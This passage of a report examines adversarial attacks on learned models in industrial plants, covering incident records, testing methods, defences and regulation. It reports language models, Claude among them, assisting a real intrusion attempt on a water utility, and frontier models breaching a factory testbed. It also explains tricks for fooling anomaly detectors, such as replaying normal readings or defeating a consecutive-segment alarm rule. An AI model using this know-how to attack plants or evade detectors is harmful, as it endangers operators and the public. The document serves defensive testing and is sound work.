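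Magika wasn't a malware detector, and its developers had said openly that they had not designed it to resist attacks. It became a weak point because other parts of the system relied on it. A plant could have a similar weakness in a model that only sorts alarms or selects which readings go to the main detector, and a benchmark of the main detector would not test that model.

An average success rate also doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A criminal who sends email attachments can easily make that many attempts, but an intruder in a waterworks may set off an alarm with the first failure.

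## Have these attacks been used against working industrial systems?

The literature search found no documented case of a malicious attack on a learned model in a working plant, factory, power grid or transport system. This finding applies only to public records, and there are good reasons why such an attack might not appear in them.

Reports often confuse attacks on a model with other kinds of attack. An intruder who guesses a password at a waterworks and opens a valve has carried out an ordinary intrusion, even if the waterworks uses AI. If the intruder used a chatbot to write a program, AI was the attacker's tool. The intruder attacks a model only by making it give a wrong output, for instance by falsifying readings so that an anomaly detector raises no alarm. A single incident can combine all three.

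### The record of attacks on models

In 2022, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or calculating gradients (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023).

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examines eight supposedly real-world cases, none of them industrial. Most come from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. Researchers carried out several of the attacks, such as copying a translation service or printing a hat patch that confuses face recognition. In two others, outsiders found ways past commercial products (Cylance's antivirus program and Proofpoint's spam filter) and told the companies.

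The clearest criminal case took place in China. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and AI-generated deepfakes to fool a government tax office's machine-learning model for face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. Their list is therefore a poor guide to how often people mislead models by simple means.

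Both searches are now old. The literature search on incidents did not include a new search of the AI Incident Database or the current ATLAS list, so it could have missed cases added since. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. The tests on commercial cars and Gmail don't count as real attacks because researchers ran them without malicious intent.

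### Ordinary intrusions in 2025 and 2026

Victims publicly confirmed 163 cyber incidents at industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026). It describes in detail five cases of attacks on control systems, some of which took place before that quarter.

| Target | What the attackers did | Result |
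|---|---|---|
| Water plant in Minot, North Dakota | Installed ransomware on the SCADA server | Staff worked manually for about 16 hours |
| Heat and power plant in Sweden | Tried to disrupt systems that control equipment | Built-in protection stopped them |
| High-speed railway in Taiwan | Sent a false radio alarm | Four trains stopped for 48 minutes |
| Fuel tanks at US petrol stations | Changed the fuel levels shown to operators | No physical damage |
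| Waterworks in five Polish towns | Changed equipment settings in some of them | Risk to the water supply |

None of the five descriptions mentions a learned model. The tank gauges were online without a password, and the railway had apparently not changed its radio settings in 19 years. SANS, a security training organisation, draws a similar conclusion from a 2026 report by the industrial security company Dragos, which found that attackers succeed because equipment is exposed and networks are poorly separated.

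The attackers who do the most damage seem to understand the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* discusses another Kaspersky review of the same quarter, which covers about forty incidents. In one, an intruder at an Israeli food producer opened refrigeration valves in a way that destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and its function for raising the chlorine level was unfinished.

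Help Net Security concludes that most attackers lack knowledge of the machinery. This is largely the article's own interpretation, although it quotes Kaspersky's researchers calling many attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The conclusion rests on a handful of cases but seems plausible. If it is right, attacks on models would be rare, because an intruder who doesn't know how a process behaves will struggle to invent readings that obey its rules.

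The closest thing to an attack on a model in these reports is intruders falsifying operators' screens. Besides the fuel tanks, Help Net Security describes intruders who, since at least March 2026, have manipulated the data displayed to operators at US government, water and energy facilities. If a model had used the same data, it would also have received false inputs, perhaps without the intruders knowing it existed. But if they changed only the display, a model reading directly from the PLC would still have received the correct values. It isn't clear from the reports whether any of these sites had such a model.

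### AI as the attacker's tool

The strongest official evidence that attackers use AI against industrial equipment dates from August 2026, when NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers look for controllers that are exposed to the internet or otherwise badly protected. The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and developing tools for later disruption. They do not name a group, though Infosecurity Magazine thinks the activity is probably linked to suspected Iranian attacks on US water systems.

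The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools, but they give no measurements. The scripts imitate legitimate monitoring software to avoid security staff's attention. This disguise might also fool a learned detector monitoring the plant's network, which would count as evasion even though nobody had calculated a perturbation. The advisory describes no such case.

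AI's contribution is clearer in a campaign in Mexico, where an unidentified attacker broke into nine government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 with help from the language models Claude and GPT-4.1. One target was the water utility for the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports, from an analysis by Dragos, that Claude independently identified a link to the industrial network as a potentially critical target. The attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the control systems. The language models sped up known methods but did not produce new ways to attack industrial systems.

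AI models got much further in a laboratory test reported in October 2026. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, let them attack an isolated testbed built to resemble a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The models reached all eight of the company's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it. A person had to approve any physical action first.

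The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, so a skilled engineer could have done the same, only more slowly. The result is therefore weak evidence about plants that have changed their passwords and restricted access to their controllers. Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the testbed, and Help Net Security does not report how many runs failed. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection for industrial equipment, as its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* shows. Still, the models moved a real robotic arm, which is good testbed evidence that AI can carry out much of an intrusion.

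Attackers can cause physical harm without AI. Over about six months, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

### Do attackers need to fool the model?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker chooses the way to reach a goal that takes the least effort, which is seldom to compute an attack on a model. Part of their evidence comes from a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. A researcher who counted only queries would conclude that the winners' attack took less effort, even if it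 had taken them far more working time.

The model may also be only one part of the defence, as at Gmail. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine learned models with other methods, and the first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. The result depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer may not be able to tell which change worked. Research rarely accounts for the money and effort an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

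Attackers do fool models by simpler means, though. The criminals mentioned earlier, who cropped and blurred images to get past a commercial phishing detector, were attacking a working model. However, most of the pages about which the detector was uncertain in July 2022 were unlike anything in its training data, so a detector can struggle even when nobody has tried to fool it. Trial and error needs no gradients either, as Nasr and colleagues point out. An intruder in a waterworks could simply send its detector old readings from a normal day. Apruzzese and colleagues do not claim that nobody attacks models, and the narrower claim in their paper's title, about gradients, is easier to defend. They still ended their conference talk with "We cannot prove it (yet)" about that narrower claim.

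Raff and colleagues accept that evasion is realistic when the attacker can query a model, but argue that most companies don't need models built to resist it. (Two of the three worked at Booz Allen.) Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are adversarial. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on adversarial inputs as on others. If all mistakes cost the same and training is free, the robust model is worthwhile only if

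z < A × p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are adversarial, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

In a plant, the share of adversarial inputs is probably far below 1%, which makes the case for robustness look weaker still. But a false alarm may cost an operator a few minutes, whereas a missed attack could flood a building. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial mistake can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one. If it costs r times as much, the same calculation gives

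z < r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial and the ordinary model is 95% accurate. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model can lose less than 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs before it does more harm overall than the ordinary model. If an adversarial mistake is 1,000 times as harmful, the robust model can lose about 8.6 points. This calculation helps identify what to estimate, but its result depends on the share of inputs that are adversarial, and there are too few recorded incidents to estimate that share. The extra training matters less for a small detector that monitors a few dozen sensors, because such a model takes little compute to train.

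Another part of their argument fits industry less well. Raff and colleagues regard robustness as mainly a second line of defence, since the worst attacks on models usually require an earlier break-in. But one of the main reasons to run an anomaly detector in a plant is to catch an intruder who has already broken in, so a detector that stops working after a break-in would be of little use. As exceptions, they recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers, and for companies whose models many customers use. These groups could include publicly owned waterworks and the vendors of industrial detectors.

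The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A successful evasion attack raises no alarm, and poisoning can look like an ordinary decline in a model's accuracy. There are also few models to attack. If only 3.5% of manufacturers used AI in production, the earlier estimate for the EU in 2024, and attackers chose victims at random, about six of 163 incidents would involve a company with such a model, and some of those models would not interest an intruder. This calculation is crude, because incidents occur worldwide and large companies are probably more likely to use AI and more attractive to criminals. But it suggests that even a perfect investigation of every incident in the quarter might have found no attack on a model.

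Cheaper AI assistance could change this. Free software already does the mathematics of most attacks, so AI would be most useful for understanding a plant. In Booz Allen's test, one model used network traffic to identify a device as a safety-critical relay. Recognising a relay is much easier than inventing consistent false readings for it, however. AI also makes ordinary intrusions easier, and attackers have little reason to fool a model while default passwords still work. As Raff and colleagues point out, attacks on models may eventually become the easiest option if companies fix only their other weaknesses.

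### What practitioners know

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 security or machine learning professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni message board. The paper uses "industry" to mean work outside universities, so the survey shows little about people who run industrial plants.

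Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. A vulnerability is a weakness that may never have been exploited, so this figure does not show that practitioners already see such attacks, though people who say they do sometimes have figures like it in mind. Some of the problems they described concerned data privacy or devices that someone could take apart and copy, rather than attempts to fool a model.

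People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant link with concern. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only 12 people. The p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a link, were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security, and 0.056 and 0.101 for those about machine learning. The usual cut-off is 0.05, so one different answer might have moved a result across it.

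Eight participants with experience of neural networks also chose the type of attack they thought best described the threat. Five chose poisoning, two evasion (altered inputs) and one model theft. Raff and colleagues, by contrast, rate poisoning as unrealistic for outsiders and evasion as realistic. The participants may have been thinking of chatbots that learn from their users, which are much easier to poison than a model trained on a plant's archived data.

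Earlier interview studies also found limited awareness. In a 2020 study of 28 organisations, most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems, and only six organisations were ready to assign staff to making models robust. A 2021 study with 72 participants found low awareness of security and privacy threats, because people put a working product first. In another study, many of the 21 practitioners interviewed had little contact with adversarial machine learning or its tools.

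Kakkad and colleagues also cite interviews at small companies in which people often couldn't distinguish attacks on models from other security problems. This makes practitioners' reports hard to interpret, since they could overcount or undercount such attacks. Someone may describe a stolen password as an attack on AI. A maintenance team whose detector missed an overflowing tank may replace the detector without checking whether anyone had altered its readings.

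## How can an operator test and protect a system, and what do the rules require?

An operator can't determine from the incident record how likely an attack on a particular plant's model is, but can still find out what an attack would do. The most useful test starts with the physical damage an attack could cause and works back to the model.

### From the damage to a requirement

In the earlier example, the water level in a tank rises by 0.2 metres an hour. If the water normally stays 0.2 metres below the rim, an intruder who holds the inlet valve open makes the tank overflow after an hour. If an operator needs 20 minutes to reach the valve and close it by hand, the anomaly detector has to raise an alarm within 40 minutes.

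The test can therefore judge an attack by how long it delays the alarm. A delay of 45 minutes counts as a success, but an attack that hides 95% of the false readings still fails if an alarm goes off after ten minutes and the operator acts on it.

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI in industry. This procedure also needs a requirement set in advance, which states how far the model's behaviour may deviate at a given strength of perturbation. For the tank, the requirement could allow a 40-minute delay under any set of false readings that agree with the flow meters.

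### Access and attacks

The next step is to list who could reach which input and choose attacks that fit. For the tank, the list might look like this.

| Who | What they can change | Attacks to try |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor who services the level sensor | One reading | Constant offset, frozen value, slow drift |
| Intruder between the SCADA system and the historian | Every reading the detector receives | Replay of a normal day, transfer attack |
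| Employee who can write to the archive | Training records | Poisoning before the next retraining |
| Supplier of the detector | The model itself | Backdoor, evasion with full knowledge |

Operators can easily overlook models that came inside purchased equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied agencies, advises operators to inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them. It also recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and let the operator turn some of them off.

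It makes sense to try the simplest attacks first. If replaying yesterday's readings hides an overflow, a gradient-based attack is unnecessary. When a gradient-based attack is used, it is also worth testing random changes of the same size, because if they work just as well, the attack was probably done incorrectly.

An operator who owns the detector can then attack it with full knowledge, which most attackers can't do. This usually gives the worst case for a particular set of reachable sensors, although a badly designed attack can perform worse with more information, as some of the ConAML results suggest. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing with attacks adapted to the defence, as Dyrmishi and colleagues do, and reporting accuracy with and without an attack.

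The attack has to target the alarm the operator sees, which may depend on more than the model's raw output. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025), a study of detectors for computer-controlled physical systems, counts a recording as under attack only after at least 100 consecutive segments look anomalous. This avoids many false alarms, but an attacker who knew the rule could make one segment in every 100 look normal and never set off the alarm. The study also tests separately on attacks the detector has encountered and on new ones. An operator should do the same, because a detector can do well on familiar attacks just by recognising them.

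An engineer who knows the process then adds its rules to the search, such as the link between flow and level. The rules should reflect what the plant checks. If nobody compares the flow meters with the level, an attacker doesn't have to keep them consistent.

### Testing the model offline

The offline test compares the model's behaviour on the same records with and without the attack. In the Confiance.ai procedure, if the deviation is slightly above the limit, the tester may reduce the perturbation until the model passes. This is a good way to find the strongest perturbation the model can tolerate, but the model has still failed the original requirement. The lower strength is acceptable only if there is reason to think an attacker couldn't exceed it.

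Many of the programme's tools simulate ordinary disturbances, such as electrical noise, camera vibration and dead pixels. A model can withstand these and still fail against a deliberate attack. One tool uses attacks from ART, including projected gradient descent. Awadid and Robert report that industrial partners have tried the procedure on weld inspection and demand forecasting, among other uses, but the results are confidential.

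Any detection rate has to come with a false-alarm rate, because a detector can catch every attack by raising the alarm all the time. Blakely compared 11 detectors at a fixed limit of 0.1% false alarms. If a detector produces one result a second, that limit allows about 86 false alarms a day. At that rate, a plant attacked once a year would have more than 31,000 false alarms for each attack. Grouping neighbouring alarms would reduce the number, but the operator would then have to test the grouping rule as part of the system.

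### Testing the whole system

Blakely ran the detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the older statistical methods detected every instance of six of the seven disturbances, while the neural networks detected at least 89% of instances for two of them. Detection rates were lower on the real facility's data. The drop varied by detector, and the neural networks did worst. The two processes share no equipment, so some of the difference may come from the process rather than the simulation. Still, an operator who chose a detector by its simulator score could have chosen badly.

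CISA and its partner agencies recommend testing in stages. Early tests can use simple models of the plant, which run quickly. Later tests should use realistic equipment that isn't in production, including physical hardware connected to a simulation. The operator should test in the live plant only after these stages.

For the tank, the tester would send the false readings over a real network while water rises in a small or simulated tank. The main result is the highest level the water reaches. The tester should also record when the alarm sounded, when the operator understood it, and whether a separate float switch stopped the inflow.

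*The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, suggests acceptance tests of this kind for industrial security in general. In one, an intruder uses a compromised engineering workstation over a connection the plant permits. In another, the operator's display shows inconsistent data, and the tester measures how long the operator takes to notice. Neither test requires a learned model, but a plant could add one to both at little extra cost.

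### What 30 failed attacks show

Suppose a tester makes 30 attempts on the testbed and none succeeds. If each has the same probability p of success and they are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

An attack that works 9.5% of the time would still fail 30 times in a row in one out of 20 such tests. Thirty straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 10%. For 30 or more attempts that all fail, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

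| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one of 30 attempts succeeds, the observed rate is 3.3% but the upper limit rises to about 15%, so both numbers belong in the report.

Testers seldom have time for the larger numbers of attempts on hardware. If each attempt on the tank takes an hour, 299 attempts take more than 12 days without a break. A reasonable compromise is to make thousands of attempts in simulation and a few dozen on hardware, and to report the two sets of results separately.

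The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty replays of the same false readings against the same detector, or 30 overlapping windows from one recording, may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Each attempt adds more evidence when the operator varies the starting level, water demand and time of day.

Even with independent attempts, the limit applies only to the attack and the system version tested. An attacker can choose a better attack, so 30 failures of the fast gradient sign method are almost no evidence of how the system would handle an intruder who replays old data.

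### Defences inside the model

Adversarial training changes what the model learns. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples, while adversarial training chooses the parameters θ that

minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where the maximum is over all permitted perturbations δ

In adversarial training, the training program attacks each batch of examples and trains the model on the altered versions. If the attack takes 40 gradient steps, each training step needs roughly 41 times as much calculation as in ordinary training. The model also usually loses accuracy on ordinary inputs. It mainly learns to resist the kind of perturbation used in training, so training against small changes to every sensor reading may not help against a large change to one.

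Instead of testing a model with attacks, an operator can use a certified bound, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer. The hand calculation for the linear fault detector described earlier is already such a proof. It shows that no attack that changes each reading by less than 0.10 can hide that fault.

A verification program can track the range of possible values through each layer of a neural network, but the ranges it computes tend to become too wide. Suppose a reading x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and one neuron computes x while another computes 1 − x. Their sum is always exactly 1, but a program that treats the two ranges separately puts it between 0.8 and 1.2. Over many layers, this widening can make it impossible to prove that a safe model is safe. Awadid and Robert note that formal methods may not be feasible for complex models, and that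 the verification tool has to be compatible with the model.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking a majority vote. With two classes and noise of standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within a straight-line distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and p is 97.5%, R is about 0.196. Each verdict may take hundreds or thousands of runs of the model, and the noise can hide small faults.

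A certificate holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model, but it covers only small changes to the input. An intruder who replaces a rising tank level with yesterday's readings makes a large change. Certificates therefore seem better suited to cameras, and to sensors that an attacker can alter only slightly, than to a compromised plant network.

### Defences around the model

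Input checks reject readings that are out of range, change too fast or contradict one another. They cost little to run, but somebody has to update the rules as the plant changes, and strict rules will reject some genuine readings. An independent sensor strengthens the checks if its signal arrives by a separate route. If two level sensors share a compromised network, an intruder can falsify both readings almost as easily as one. CISA and its partners also mention human senses as an alternative sensor, so an operator could check the level by looking into the tank.

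Raff and colleagues propose protecting training data with a digital signature for each record and its label. A device signs the pair when the label is assigned, and the training program checks the signature before using the record. If someone later changes "worn" to "healthy", the check fails and the plant can go back to an older, trusted copy. The signing keys need to be managed carefully, and a signature doesn't help if the reading was false before the device signed it or if a dishonest employee assigned the wrong label.

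Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of the model's outputs by hand. Besides finding errors, this gives an upper estimate of how common attacks are, which the operator needs to decide whether a robust model is worthwhile. By the same calculation as above, if an operator checks 299 random outputs and finds no tampering, probably no more than about 1% of all outputs are adversarial. The check works only if it uses independent evidence, such as an inspection of the bearing, because a falsified reading in the archive looks genuine.

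Hard limits and interlocks prevent damage even if the model fails completely. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve can stop the inflow regardless of the detector's output. These devices need testing and maintenance, and they sometimes stop a process that is running normally.

Shutting down isn't always safe. Eurasia Review points out that a furnace or a railway may need to keep running in a defined way when a security system fails. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual control. They also advise against adding AI where an established tool would do. NSA (2025), in its summary of the guidance, recommends using AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. An ordinary high-level alarm is sometimes the best defence because it has no model for an attacker to fool.

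Few defences have faced an attacker who knows about them. The table collects what the studies described earlier found.

| Defence | Result against an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Weak: detectors of delayed messages found 5–7% of the attack; false maintenance orders on 48.5% of healthy engine records |
| Detector of unusual readings | Weak: false maintenance orders on 50.4% of records |
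| Check against past predictions | Strong against one attempt (4.6%), weak against repeated ones (63.8%) |
| Secret key that scrambles the input | Fairly strong: attack succeeded about 20% of the time without the key |
| Alarm for readings that are too clean | Not tested |
| Changing power-line settings and retraining detectors | Tested only against an attacker with outdated knowledge |

None of these studies tested a hard-wired interlock against an attack on a model. Attacking the model can't disable a device that doesn't use the model's output, but an intruder might reach the device some other way, or an engineer might have wired it to the same PLC.

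### Official advice

Nine agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the joint guidance of December 2025. Besides staged testing, CISA and its partners recommend regular red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system) and threat models that include adversarial inputs and poisoning. They state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

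All of this is voluntary, and the guidance sets no minimum level of robustness. In its fictional example of a maintenance model for a generator, the company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but says only that false alarms should be rare.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is also voluntary. It gives attacks shared names and reviews the known defences and their limits, which helps an operator write a threat model. It doesn't specify how many attack attempts a test needs or how many may succeed.

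NIST is also revising its main guide to the security of industrial systems, SP 800-82. In January 2026, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI, machine learning and the detection of abnormal behaviour. NIST released the draft on 21 September and is accepting comments until 30 November. The list of changes in the announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2026), includes more on water systems, freight rail, and network monitoring and detection, but nothing on AI, though the draft itself may still discuss it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a separate preliminary draft, covers AI and cyber-security but isn't specific to industrial equipment.

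Binding US rules are scarce even for ordinary industrial security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*, an industry coalition complained in October 2026 that no directive sets minimum practices for the federal government's industrial systems. Only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their connected equipment. A CISA directive wouldn't bind private operators. Searches for newer US documents may need the term "super intelligence", because a September 2026 order directs agencies to write it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

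### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The Act doesn't specify which attacks to run in a test, how large a perturbation to allow or what attack success rate is too high.

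A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first covers safety components in the management of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The second covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The 2024 list of products includes machinery, lifts and pressure equipment. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. (The groups described here are those of the 2024 text, and the amendment may have changed more than the dates.)

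The Act's introductory text gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of a safety component, but excludes components used solely for cyber-security. An anomaly detector that a waterworks runs only to catch intruders would therefore probably not be high-risk, even though researchers attack this kind of model most often. It might be high-risk if it also warned of dangerous pressure. Most product maintenance models and demand forecasts would probably not be high-risk either, unless a failure could endanger people or property.

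Article 15 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A waterworks that builds a high-risk model for its own use would count as the provider. The Act lists cars among the regulated products but doesn't apply Article 15 to them directly. Instead, the EU has to take the requirement into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

### Vehicle and industrial standards

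UN Regulation 155 is binding for vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, including those in the EU. Manufacturers must manage cyber risks and test their security measures before approval, but the regulation sets no maximum success rate for attacks that use altered traffic signs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract.

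The main family of security standards for industrial control is IEC 62443, which focuses on areas such as access, network zones and secure components. CISA and its partners judge that current international AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing, but they point operators to several from ETSI, a European standards body, including baseline security requirements for AI models. The literature search did not cover the full texts of the vehicle and industrial standards, so they may contain more on learned models than is reported here.

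Tekeste and colleagues distinguish robustness, a property of a model, from governance, which can require evidence of robustness but gives no direct technical assurance of it. A supplier could therefore comply with every text described here and still deliver a detector that misses a replayed recording. Until a regulator sets a pass mark, an operator can write one into the purchase contract, such as no overflow in 299 independent simulated attempts by an attacker who can change every reading the detector receives.
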